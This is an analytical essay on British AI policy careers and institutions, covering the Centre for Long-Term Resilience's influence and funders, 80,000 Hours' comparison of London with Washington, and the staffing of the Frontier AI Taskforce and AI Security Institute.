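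In 2022 the government appointed a head of resilience in the Cabinet Office, which falls well short of the office Hilton described. That summer the Institute for Government found that central coordination of risk had been weak during the pandemic and that a promised update to the resilience strategy was late. CLTR had supported the Institute's project on extreme risks, so the finding is not fully independent evidence for CLTR's case. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending, reported in December 2023 that ministers had strengthened the arrangements for managing national risks since 2021, but its report, *Government resilience*, was about extreme weather, not AI.

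### How much credit CLTR can claim

CLTR has published its own accounts of which recommendations ministers took up. The two most relevant concern the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy of 2022 and the Biological Security Strategy of 2023. Such accounts are worth reading because a think tank that commented on a draft knows what it asked for, but it may overstate its influence because it has to raise money from people who want to see results.

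Founders Pledge, an independent evaluator, recommended CLTR to donors in August 2023, but its evaluation cites CLTR's own posts for two claims. One is that the Ministry of Defence had adopted many of CLTR's recommendations on AI, and the other is about biosecurity. A partial copy of the evaluation in Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* keeps the original links. Founders Pledge may have done further checks, but the sources it cites for these two claims are not independent.

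The claim about defence is also hard to reconcile with *Future Proof*. The ministry weakened the nuclear proposal and did not adopt the one on autonomous weapons. CLTR may have had more success with advice it gave privately or later, but outsiders cannot check this.

Its influence on the National AI Strategy is more plausible. In June and July 2021, CLTR publicly asked for extreme risks to have a firm place in the strategy. The text published that September included the sentence about taking non-aligned artificial general intelligence seriously. In it, the government also promised to assess its own technical expertise, one of the subjects of the AI chapter.

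Researchers at Oxford, Cambridge and DeepMind used much the same language about alignment, and some officials knew the arguments already. Only the drafts could show who proposed the sentence, and governments rarely publish drafts. CLTR probably helped, because it asked for something very similar at the right time and had the contacts to be heard. There is no good public evidence that the sentence would have been left out without CLTR.

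Hilton made similar arguments about risk through a parliamentary group, in a CSER paper written with Caroline Baylon, and in CLTR's report, which can make it difficult to divide the credit. Each organisation could fairly list the government's review of its risk assessment among the things it had worked for, so donors who added up those lists would count the same change three times.

### Who pays

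CLTR does not charge the government for advice and depends on grants. According to the EA Forum, by June 2022 it had received over $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, in three grant rounds, and $100,000 from Effective Altruism Funds' Infrastructure Fund. Most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic.

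CLTR's 2022 annual report also recorded more than £1 million from a private foundation that mainly supports social responsibility and projects in poorer countries, and $100,000 from the Powoki Foundation, which is concerned with risks from AI and synthetic biology. On those figures, the Survival and Flourishing Fund provided roughly two-thirds of the money.

Open Philanthropy then became CLTR's main donor. In August 2024 the foundation awarded CLTR £4 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* (2024), and promised to match up to £3 million raised elsewhere. Since renamed Coefficient Giving, it mostly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

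The matching offer gives CLTR a reason to find other donors, but it would have to raise a lot from them to reduce Open Philanthropy's share of its funding by much. If CLTR raised exactly £3 million elsewhere, Open Philanthropy would be giving £7 million out of £10 million. CLTR would have to raise more than £7 million from others in three years to bring that share below half.

An official might reasonably wonder how far such advice reflects the donors' priorities. Donors can influence it by funding organisations that already share their concerns, even if they dictate no recommendations. Other concerns then have fewer well-paid people explaining them to ministers.

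There is some evidence of narrowness. Ten of the eleven people who wrote *Future Proof* had a post or affiliation at the Future of Humanity Institute or CSER, and the eleventh, Leung, worked for OpenAI, as the report disclosed. When the report came out in June 2021, the EA Forum listed climate change among CLTR's subjects, but the report concentrated on AI and biosecurity because those risks got much less attention in policy circles. Favouring neglected problems is a standard rule in effective altruism. The AI chapter mentioned discrimination and unemployment as risks, but its proposals dealt much more fully with defence, expertise and safety research.

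The Centre for Long-Term Resilience describes itself as independent and non-partisan, and says it gives the government impartial advice. It says it draws on only "some of the ideas" of effective altruism, alongside academic research on catastrophic risk, risk management in private companies, and social justice, by which it means concern for the victims of disasters. It aims to work with a broad coalition of officials, academics, think tanks and businesses.

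This describes what CLTR intends but does not address the effect of money on its choice of subjects. Still, a small team has to choose some subjects, and "work on what others neglect" is a defensible rule. The concern about donors is a good reason for officials to also seek advice from people with other priorities. It is a much weaker reason to reject a particular proposal, such as the compute fund, which an official can judge on its merits.

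### Working at CLTR

CLTR had very few staff when 80,000 Hours recommended it. One of its early recruits was Jess Whittlestone, who had helped write the AI chapter at CSER and became CLTR's head of AI policy. CLTR reported eight employees in its accounts for the year to November 2023 and 15 a year later, still fewer than CDEI had in 2021.

The Centre had £3.84 million in the bank in November 2024, enough to pay 15 people £80,000 each for about three years. Piers Millett, one of the biosecurity specialists behind *Future Proof*, became a director that month, and Dannreuther left the board at the end of the year.

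*AI policy manager/senior AI policy manager*, a Centre for Long-Term Resilience job advert that probably dates from 2025, describes a role that was about 60% policy development, which meant choosing problems, interviewing experts and writing recommendations. Another 25% was dealing with the government, and the rest was helping colleagues. The AI team had recently run workshops on AI legislation with officials and civil society groups, sent the AI Security Institute proposals on preparing for advanced AI, and argued for regulation at a meeting with the Secretary of State.

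By then CLTR was openly campaigning for rules on companies developing the most advanced AI, which it had not proposed in 2021. Its main contacts were in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the department's abolition in July 2026 will have forced CLTR to rebuild some of those relationships in the Cabinet Office. Civil service staff turnover may not affect think tanks directly, but they have to keep introducing themselves to new officials.

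The salary was £65,388 to £93,723. The bottom was close to the pay of the Grade 7 data ethicists the government was recruiting in London in October 2025, but the top was about a third higher than theirs. CLTR could sometimes sponsor a visa, so it was a possible employer for people whose nationality kept them out of the civil service.

It did not require a particular degree, but it wanted experience in research, policy or advocacy on AI or a similar subject, and "ideally some understanding of the UK government". A few years in the civil service would therefore have been good preparation, as they were for both founders. New graduates would have struggled to get in directly. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience was still hiring in January 2026, but a career plan that relied on one organisation of this size would have been very risky.

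### The parliamentary group and the research centres

The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations offered even fewer jobs. Cambridge students helped start it in 2017, and it worked closely with CSER. Its coordinator arranged events, briefed MPs and peers, and urged them to ask ministers about long-term risks. The job gave Hilton direct access to politicians early in the debate, but few others could follow him. It suited someone who already understood government and could work almost alone.

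CSER was a more conventional employer. It hired academics, and influencing policy was part of the job for some of them. Haydn Belfield, for example, was a research associate and project manager there, and wrote the chapter of *Future Proof* on research funding. Researchers also sent written evidence to parliamentary inquiries, and CLTR's proposal for a defence software regulator drew on one such submission about defence procurement. Academics could therefore contribute to policy without leaving research, though somebody else usually had to turn their papers into requests to departments.

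An academic post was not necessarily more secure than a think-tank job. The Future of Humanity Institute, which employed five of the people who worked on *Future Proof*, closed in April 2024.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside that institute and became independent in 2021. In 2022 Markus Anderljung, another contributor to *Future Proof*, announced a three-person policy team there. He led it, Lennart Heim worked on compute, and Jonas Schuett worked on how AI companies govern themselves.

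The team planned to concentrate on whether governments could use access to computing power to monitor or restrict dangerous AI development, how company boards could control risk, and which rules would help with advanced AI. The question of rules included whether regulators should target foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which many products depend. These plans went well beyond the AI proposals in *Future Proof*, which mostly concerned the government's own spending and behaviour.

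GovAI also expected to leave much of the advocacy to others, whereas CLTR's staff spent a large part of their time with officials. GovAI's intended audience was the governments of the United States, Britain and the European Union, and the AI companies. Anderljung worked from the San Francisco Bay Area, and recruits could join him there, work in Oxford or work remotely. The team therefore suited people who wanted to think about AI rules in general better than those mainly interested in Whitehall, who would have spent much of their time on other countries.

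The early openings were for research scholars, of whom the team hoped to hire two, and for a three-month fellowship. An undergraduate commenting on the announcement asked whether there was anything for people just starting their careers. Anderljung said that the centre had used undergraduates as research assistants and might take exceptional ones as fellows, but expected to work best with people who already knew the field or had useful experience from another. Kirsten, the civil servant who had advised applicants on government jobs, suggested an internship or job in local or national government, with a regulator or at a technology company, and told the student to notice whom decision-makers listened to.

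## London compared with Washington

80,000 Hours thought Washington mattered more than London for people free to choose between them. In his 2021 profile, Todd called the US government "probably the most important nation in shaping AI development right now" and added that similar roles in other countries "can also be useful". He did not say how much less useful they were, or whether the same ranking applied to British citizens.

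### Where the ranking came from

This reasoning predates Todd's profile. In *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*, Bowerman (2019) argued that the US government would probably be a key actor in how companies develop advanced AI and how society uses it. He worried about a "race to the bottom", in which developers neglect safety to stay ahead of one another. Governments could start or prevent such a race, so he wanted more people with AI expertise and a concern for the long term to work in the US government, and thought there was room for hundreds.

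The online version of 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) was revised in July 2023. Some of the original wording survives in the summary 80,000 Hours posted to the Forum in 2019 and in an extract on Giving Compass, a website for donors.

In 2019 Bowerman told readers who were not American that some of the best long-term positions "won't be open to you". The 2023 version is gentler and calls those jobs much harder to get. His 2019 examples of the leading companies working towards artificial general intelligence were DeepMind, in London, and OpenAI, an American company. The 2023 list adds Anthropic, which is also American.

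Bowerman also wrote in 2019 that he had seen little sign of governments engaging with the more speculative, long-term risks, though 80,000 Hours later removed that sentence. Since neither government was yet doing much about these risks, he was ranking Washington on power it might use in the future.

Bowerman had talked to three senior American officials, three federal employees who worked on science and technology, three congressional staffers, and various advisers and AI researchers. Batty's sources for the 2017 review had been British. Bowerman thanked Batty for his help, but there is no sign that either set out to compare the two countries. The closest thing to a direct comparison in 2019 was one sentence in the comments on the Forum post, where someone suggested that British citizens might do better to focus on British AI policy.

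### Citizenship and security clearance

For most readers, citizenship mattered more than the ranking. Most federal jobs require American citizenship, according to 80,000 Hours' current guide, *AI policy in the US government*. Some congressional offices can hire permanent residents, and many think tanks hire foreigners. A British graduate who wanted a federal post would usually need to get permanent residence, live in the country for five more years and then become a citizen.

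Many national security jobs also require a security clearance, which can take from a few months to more than a year. Recent drug use, dual citizenship or having many close foreign friends can count against an applicant. A Briton who became a dual British-American citizen might therefore qualify for a federal job but struggle to get clearance for the posts Bowerman thought most relevant to advanced AI.

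Britain's civil service accepted Commonwealth citizens, so a Canadian or Indian graduate who wanted to work in government on AI had a much better chance in London than in Washington. The AI Security Institute has since said in its job adverts that it may be able to hire people of any nationality.

The ranking was therefore useful only to a small audience of dual nationals, people prepared to spend a decade becoming American, and think-tank researchers and donors, who could choose where to put their time or money. Everyone else had to compare jobs within their own country.

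### Getting in

The British advice for new graduates was to apply for the Fast Stream and ordinary junior posts. For the United States, 80,000 Hours did not generally recommend entry-level jobs in federal departments, because it is very hard to rise through the bureaucracy from the bottom. It recommended that graduates first take a law degree, ideally at Yale or Harvard, or a master's in policy, international relations or machine learning at one of a few top universities.

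Fellowships were the other main route. The Horizon Fellowship, TechCongress and the science fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science all place people in government for a limited period. Many fellowships also expect applicants to have an advanced degree. The charity also recommended the Presidential Management Fellows programme, the nearest American equivalent of the Fast Stream, but President Trump ended it in February 2025.

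A graduate can also work for a member of Congress, often with only a first degree. The first job may be mostly answering phones, but the charity thought people would learn more and make more useful contacts there than in a junior federal post, and could later join the staff of a committee that writes legislation.

The American routes take more time and money, and they depend more on where a person studied. According to *The US AI policy landscape*, a November 2025 guide by 80,000 Hours, 41% of mid-level and senior staff in Biden's White House had an Ivy League degree. The British civil service requires fewer credentials, so a graduate there could be working on policy at 22, while an American who followed the advice might still be studying at 25.

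The charity advised readers to prefer an early-career policy job at a leading AI company to one at a similar level in Washington, because the companies were, for the time being, more relevant to AI development and had fewer senior staff. Google DeepMind was on its list, so a Londoner could follow this advice without a visa. Such jobs were scarce, however, and moving from one into the US government would still have required US citizenship.

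Government pays less than business in both countries. Officials in Britain usually work about 40 hours a week, though senior ones work longer, while people who want to rise quickly in Washington often work up to 80. GovAI runs the same kind of fellowship in both cities, which allows a rough comparison of think-tank pay. 80,000 Hours' job board lists the summer 2027 fellowships at about $25,000 in Washington and £14,000 (roughly $19,000) in Britain.

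### The top jobs

In Britain a career official can become the head of a department, and only ministers and about a hundred special advisers are political appointees. A US administration appoints about 4,000 people, who fill most of the highest posts. Below them, career officials hold most of the roughly 7,000 positions in the Senior Executive Service. 80,000 Hours thought political appointees were likely to have the most influence over American AI policy.

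The American system is faster for outsiders. Academics, executives and think-tank researchers can go straight into senior posts, whereas a British graduate has to climb for about 15 years. Dean Ball, a think-tank researcher who wrote a newsletter on AI, joined the White House science office as a senior adviser in spring 2025. He worked on the administration's AI Action Plan and left that August, after about four months. Statecraft interviewed him shortly afterwards for *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. A British official in their thirties would be very unlikely to get that close to a national plan so quickly, but would have a more secure job.

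The faster routes in Washington require party loyalty. Jobs in Congress are nearly always partisan. Anybody who has worked for or donated to one party may find it hard to work for the other, and appointees normally leave when their party loses the White House. Someone who commits to a party in 2019 may have to wait years for it to win power, and miss the decisions they trained to work on.

Only about a tenth of the White House's 2,000 or so staff are political appointees, so American career officials can also get close to power. The career officials Bowerman interviewed told stories much like those of Batty's Treasury official. They said they had started programmes worth tens of millions of dollars, saved hundreds of millions or redirected billions. 80,000 Hours had not been able to check these stories. The officials also said they more often did good by stopping harmful policies than by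 starting good ones. Stopping a policy is easier from a modest post and leaves even less evidence.

### Think tanks and the revolving door

Many government posts in Washington change hands after an election, so its think tanks supply administrations with staff and employ those staff when their party is out of power. A researcher there can write about export controls one year and administer them the next.

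Todd recommended the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University alongside the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR). CSET opened in January 2019 and planned to spend its first two years on AI. *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* (Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold, 2019) says that part of CSET's purpose was to prepare a generation of policymakers, analysts and diplomats. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, and one of its researchers, Ben Buchanan, later worked on technology policy in Biden's White House.

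CSET also had much more money than CLTR. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million over five years to get started, while CLTR had raised a little over $4 million by the middle of 2022. A junior researcher therefore had many more openings in Washington. Open Philanthropy was also 80,000 Hours' largest funder, so the charity's preference for Washington and the foundation's spending there are not independent judgements.

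The movement of people between donors' organisations and government attracts criticism. In 2024 Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, wrote to federal agencies about a scheme that lets outside organisations lend staff to the government. He argued that AI fellows might be shaping policy to suit their funders, and he named Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports both think tanks. The *Washington Examiner*'s "Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy" reports his letters, but notes that ties to CSET do not prove that its donors dictated anyone's opinions.

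In Britain people have mostly moved the other way, from government to outside organisations. CLTR's founders and Sam Hilton had all left the civil service before they advised it from outside. A British think tank is less useful than a Washington one as a step towards a senior government job, because far fewer of those jobs are open to outsiders, though fellowships have opened some since 2021.

### The two budget tables

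80,000 Hours made the same calculation for both countries, dividing public money by the number of officials. It arrived at $142 million a year for each of about 12,000 senior officials and political appointees in the United States, and £157 million for each of 5,100 senior civil servants in Britain. The two figures count different things, so their similarity does not show that a senior job offers about the same influence in either capital.

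According to the American text, the charity divided a discretionary budget of $1.2 trillion among 12,000 officials, which would give $100 million each. The published figure of $142 million each instead implies a budget of $1.7 trillion, which a footnote gives as the level of discretionary spending by 2022. The charity seems to have updated the table but not the sentence above it.

Discretionary spending is the part of the federal budget that Congress decides every year. It excludes programmes such as Social Security, the American state pension, while the British £802 billion covers all government spending. The table below compares the two countries on the same basis, at $1.30 to the pound, roughly the rate in 2017.

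| Spending counted | Per senior American | Per senior Briton |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $142 million | $204 million (£157 million) |
| All spending, using each article's own year | $533 million | $204 million |
| All spending, both in about 2018 | $342 million | $204 million |
| Discretionary spending, both in about 2018 | $100 million | about $92 million |

The second row uses the $6.4 trillion federal budget in the 2023 revision, and the third uses actual federal spending of about $4.1 trillion in 2018. The fourth again uses the article's $1.2 trillion. Its British figure depends on the assumption that 45% of the £802 billion was departments' own budgets, the nearest equivalent to American discretionary spending.

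Total government spending per senior person in government is between 1.7 and 2.6 times as high in the US as in Britain. But most of the difference comes from programmes that officials cannot redirect. The two countries are roughly equal in the money per senior person that governments can move between purposes. The US government is far larger, but it also has more than twice as many senior people.

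So the budget tables support neither ranking Washington far above London nor putting London first. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that both the American and British figures double-count, and that much of officials' influence has little to do with budgets.

The averages also don't show how much each country spends on AI. According to *The US AI policy landscape*, American departments spent about $11 billion on autonomous military systems in 2024, while Britain's whole AI Sector Deal came to about £1 billion. A defence official in Washington could influence far more AI spending than any British official could.

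### How many recruits Britain could use

80,000 Hours also estimated how many people should train for American AI policy. It thought at least 20 senior officials should understand advanced AI, because at least that many senior offices would probably deal with it. If a typical entrant had about a 10% chance of reaching a senior role, 200 people would have to enter the field.

The American figure of twenty senior posts is one in 600 of that country's 12,000 senior officials, and the same proportion of Britain's 5,100 would be eight or nine. Counting one post per office gives a similar number. Number 10, the Treasury, the Cabinet Office, the Foreign Office, the Ministry of Defence, the Home Office, the business and digital departments and the Government Office for Science make nine, and a separate AI unit makes ten. If each entrant had a 10% chance of reaching one of these posts, Britain would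 have needed between 85 and 100 entrants.

The 10% figure is the weakest part of the estimate. The charity's simple model suggested that someone in a federal job in Washington would spend an average of 6% of their career in the Senior Executive Service. The charity did not show how it reached that figure, and dividing 7,000 senior posts by its own count of 370,000 federal employees in Washington gives about 2%. In Britain, 3.5% of officials at HEO or above were in the senior civil service in 2017. If entrants did no better than that, Britain would have needed between 240 and 285 of them.

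The charity expected its readers to do better than average, and the Fast Stream exists to promote people quickly, so 10% is not absurd. But the estimate also assumes that everyone who reaches a senior post will work on AI there. British officials change jobs often, so perhaps half would be working on something else when the important decisions came up, which would again double the number of entrants needed.

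By the charity's own method, Britain was short of people, since even the lowest of these figures was well above the number available. If each of the 40 or so effective altruists whom Hilton counted in the civil service had a 10% chance of becoming a senior official, about four would do so, and perhaps one or two of those would work on AI. Britain would also have run out of useful posts sooner than America, so a recruit in 2019 could make more difference than the two-hundredth recruit would have.

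### The case for London

Britain had fewer people competing for ministers' attention, at least on long-term risks from AI. It has about a fifth of America's population but, on the estimates above, between two-fifths and half as many relevant senior posts. If the same proportion of people in each country wanted such posts, Britain would have about twice as many posts per candidate.

Jobs were still hard to get, as the Fast Stream's odds show. London gave people access once they were inside government or had a reputation, as Hilton and CLTR's founders did. In Washington, a group as small as CLTR would have had to compete with CSET, RAND, the Brookings Institution and dozens of others.

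Moving between jobs was also easier in the British government. Bowerman's article warned that people could only influence AI policy if they were in the right place at the right time, which meant guessing which part of government would win the arguments over who was responsible. British officials faced the same problem, as the repeated moves of the AI teams show, but junior officials could often change subject easily and follow the work.

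DeepMind was Britain's most important advantage. In 2021 Todd described it as probably the largest group in the Western world trying to build artificial general intelligence. It was one of the best sources of expertise on advanced AI, and because it was based in London, British officials and researchers could meet its staff without crossing the Atlantic.

Supporters of the London route also thought Britain could try out policies that others might copy, and could bring rivals together. Before 2022, there was little evidence for this beyond Britain's diplomatic habits and ambitions. The case looks stronger now, because Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023, and other governments have taken up results from the AI Security Institute, according to *Reflections on AISI*, an essay from inside the institute.

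A test case is most useful when other countries have a reason to copy it. A method for testing AI models is easy to copy, since any government can use it and no company needs to lose much. But the American government might refuse to copy a binding limit on what companies may build, and most of the companies it was meant for would still be American.

### Little leverage over American companies

The main argument for Washington is the US government's power to regulate AI, and this argument has become stronger since 2019. 80,000 Hours now describes the US government as likely to be the most consequential AI regulator in the world, because it has jurisdiction over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and over important parts of the chip supply chain.

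Google DeepMind's American ownership weakens one of the best arguments for London. Its headquarters and many of its researchers are in Britain, so British law applies to what they do there. But Google has owned it since 2014 and can move work between countries. Ministers who imposed severe rules would have to consider whether research, or the next laboratory, would go elsewhere.

Britain can also regulate what foreign companies sell to British customers. That gives it some power, but its market is small enough that a company can delay a product there instead of redesigning it for everybody. The US government does not face that problem with companies whose headquarters, investors and largest market are in the United States.

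Chips are the clearest example of the difference. According to *The US AI policy landscape*, the first Trump administration mostly blacklisted individual Chinese firms, such as Huawei. Biden's officials replaced this with broad restrictions on selling advanced chips and persuaded allies to follow. In 2025 Trump rolled back the broad controls. Each change affected who could train advanced AI worldwide, but a British official could at most have advised the Americans or helped carry out Britain's part.

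The same episode shows why American influence can be short-lived. An official who spent two years designing Biden's controls could see the next administration undo them. Even in its revised form, Bowerman's article says that most people working on American AI policy will probably have little social impact, and it recommends the career because a few might have a great deal. It also admits that nobody knows how much concern about the long term would help an official make better decisions than a talented colleague who lacks that concern.

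### The choice in 2026

80,000 Hours still ranks the US above Britain. Its 2025 guide calls the US government possibly "the single most important actor" in how AI develops. For people who expect the most important decisions within three to five years, it suggests focusing on AI earlier and considering jobs in Congress, where promotion can be quick. A British graduate with the same expectation has no equivalent advice for the civil service, because reaching Grade 7 takes about three to five years.

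Commentators disagree about Britain's prospects as a middle-sized power. An 80,000 Hours podcast with Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, starts from the claim that most countries "face bleak AI futures". Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, think the new prime minister still has a chance to influence Britain's course, but not for long, and will have to balance domestic priorities against a more dangerous international situation. Their argument gives people already in Whitehall a reason to act soon, but is less encouraging for anyone who has yet to apply.

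GovAI grew up in a British university, so its expansion into Washington is useful evidence for comparing the two cities. It opened an office there in 2025, and *Head of US Policy*, its 2026 job advert, calls the office central to its plans. GovAI's American policy team has six researchers and may grow to dozens. The advertised job pays between $170,000 and $205,000, and GovAI can sponsor an American work visa for it, so a Briton with the right experience could work on American policy without becoming a citizen.

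GovAI held fellowships in both London and Washington for the first time in 2025, with a record 74 people over the year, and opened a new London office. It now takes 60 to 70 fellows twice a year, according to *Talent Program Manager*, its advert for a London job paying £83,000 to £105,000. About 0.5% of applicants get a fellowship, compared with 1% for the Fast Stream in 2025. This largely undercuts the old idea that London was the less crowded choice, at least for people hoping to enter through a think tank.

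## How the advice held up after 2022

The 2017 advice depended on recruits already being in government when ministers first had to deal with advanced AI. Ministers first had to do so in 2023, when a graduate who had joined in 2018 would have been a Grade 7 at most. That year ministers created some of the most interesting AI jobs in the world and filled many of them from outside the civil service.

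### The taskforce and the summit

In June 2023 the UK government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on AI since 2018, to chair its new Foundation Model Taskforce. According to the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers modelled it on the pandemic-era Vaccine Taskforce and gave it an initial £100 million. Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan.

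In September the team was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce and published its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Hogarth wrote in it that when he arrived, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had about 1,500 civil servants but only one researcher with experience of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. This was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April after Donelan recruited him. Hogarth credited him with influencing many of the government's plans for AI safety. Rajkumar was advising a cabinet minister within months of leaving his university, whereas 80,000 Hours expected a graduate recruit to need about 15 years to reach the senior civil service.

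The Taskforce hired researchers who had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research. Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director and kept his university post. Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience with frontier AI. The total rose from three when he arrived to more than 50 eleven weeks later, and to 150 by his second report (Hogarth, in *Frontier AI Taskforce*). This measure makes the team look bigger than it was, because one senior academic can add as many years as several junior researchers. Headcount is a clearer measure, and the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) puts it at more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024.

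Persuading machine learning researchers to join was the hardest part of the job, according to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. Their pay had soared, and many wanted the prestige of a leading company and the chance to learn there. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised the Taskforce unusual access to their models, so it could offer researchers that access and the computing power to study the models, as well as a public role at a time when ministers were paying attention.

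Britain held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 and used it to turn the Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI safety and agreed to an international review of the scientific evidence. Eleven countries and the leading companies also agreed to work together on safety tests. AISI then staffed the review, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired.

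### Where career officials fitted in

Ollie Ilott, the Taskforce's first director, was a career official. He had run the prime minister's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. He had also led teams working on Brexit. His career was close to the one 80,000 Hours recommended in 2017, which ran through central departments and private offices, and it led to one of the most important AI jobs in Whitehall.

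Hogarth praised Ilott for recruiting and building teams, and did not mention any earlier work on AI. Ilott's career is good evidence that a strong official can move to an important subject when it appears, but it isn't evidence that the official needs to have worried about that subject for years.

The table shows how some of the main figures at the Taskforce and AISI got there.

| Person | Main post | Background |
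|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair from June 2023 | Technology investor |
| Ollie Ilott | Director from 2023 to 2025 | Number 10 and the Cabinet Office |
| Yarin Gal | Research director from 2023 | Oxford academic |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer from 2024 | AI governance research and OpenAI |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director from autumn 2025 | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
| Henry de Zoete | Director from August 2026 | Government adviser and start-up founder |
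| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer from August 2026 | Cabinet Office |

Career officials mostly ran the organisation, while outsiders ran the research. Nate Burnikell is a partial exception, and his career shows that an able generalist could end up managing scientists. His official biography, the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*, lists work on the Covid-19 taskforce, supply chains and the scheme that housed Ukrainian refugees. He then became the AI taskforce's head of safety, and later led AISI's technical research and evaluation teams as deputy director of its research unit.

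Officials also rose to more senior posts. Beaumont replaced Ilott because Ilott had become interim director general for AI across the whole department, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont had worked in government since 2007. De Zoete is harder to classify because he founded a company but was also, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026), a long-standing government adviser on AI and technology who helped to set up the institute.

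The advice held up less well on which teams to join. Ministers put the Taskforce outside the Office for AI, and CDEI's earlier work on assurance was the closest either CDEI or the Office had come to testing advanced models. Antony Declercq, however, did move from digital policy to AI safety. He worked on digital regulation at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport before becoming AISI's head of institutional strategy, according to RAND's *Antony Declercq*. He led the government's work on designing institutions to regulate AI security, and has since moved to RAND Europe, a research organisation.

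AISI's careers page now describes both Gal and Geoffrey Irving, who was its chief scientist, as former holders of their posts. Hiring experts directly brought knowledge into government quickly, but government still had trouble keeping it.

### The eleven people behind *Future Proof*

Another way to test the advice is to follow people who cared about extreme risks before 2022, here the eleven who wrote *Future Proof*, CLTR's 2021 report. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lists their names. Dashes in the table mark unconfirmed posts.

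| Author | 2021 | 2023 | Latest confirmed position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | Future of Humanity Institute | Future of Humanity Institute | – |
| Angus Mercer | CLTR | CLTR | CLTR director |
| Sophie Dannreuther | CLTR | CLTR | Left CLTR's board at the end of 2024 |
| Haydn Belfield | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | – | – |
| Jess Whittlestone | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | CLTR | – |
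| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Frontier AI Taskforce, then AISI | AISI vice-chair, from September 2026 |
| Markus Anderljung | Future of Humanity Institute | Centre for the Governance of AI | – |
| Cassidy Nelson | Future of Humanity Institute | – | – |
| Gregory Lewis | Future of Humanity Institute | – | – |
| Piers Millett | Future of Humanity Institute | – | CLTR director, from November 2024 |
| Sam Hilton | Parliamentary group for future generations | – | – |

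Leung is the only one of the eleven with a confirmed government job after 2021. She joined in October 2023 and became chief technology officer the following spring. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) reports a third role, as security adviser to the AI Taskforce that now directs the government's strategy.

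She reached these posts through research on AI governance and a job at an AI company, without rising through the civil service grades. Mercer, Dannreuther and Hilton had all been civil servants before 2021, and none of them is confirmed to have returned. Most moves in this group were therefore from government to outside bodies.

Little more can be concluded from these eleven people. They were in the sample because they were already well connected enough to write a report for the government, and seven of them worked at two university institutes. The sample leaves out ordinary readers of 80,000 Hours who joined the Fast Stream in 2018, as well as those who applied and failed. The table also has gaps, and one or two unrecorded government posts would change the findings. Leung's success does not show that *Future Proof* helped her, since AISI was looking for people with her experience anyway.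 A fair test would follow everyone the charity advised between 2017 and 2021, but nobody seems to have published such a study.

### Why Britain turned to AI safety

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the obvious explanation for the timing of the AI summit. When Sunak announced it the following June, policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), and hundreds of scientists and executives had just signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But politicians in other countries had seen the same chatbot and the same statement, so these don't explain why Britain was the country that called the summit.

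Sunak's personal interest helps explain this. He had the Taskforce report to him and gave up a senior member of his own office to run it. Before the summit, he lobbied other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm" (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*). No official could have ordered any of this. If Sunak had been indifferent, Britain might still have set up a testing team, but probably a smaller one, and later.

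Sunak's motives for calling the Bletchley summit are open to argument. Afterwards, the Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* called it a brief success and suggested that he was thinking of his legacy, and perhaps of his future, since some people thought he might want a job in Silicon Valley. He later sought permission to become a paid adviser to Anthropic, and Acoba's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025) is the official response from the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs. That is a reason to look carefully at his dealings with AI companies, but a job two years later is weak evidence of why he called the summit.

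AI companies had access to Sunak. Demis Hassabis, now the chair of Google DeepMind, briefed him in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). Hassabis was also the guest at a cabinet meeting in November 2024 where Keir Starmer's ministers, who were short of money, agreed the government's commitment to AI. The two prime ministers had rather different priorities. Access explains how ministers came to hear an argument, but they seem to have listened for what they needed at the time.

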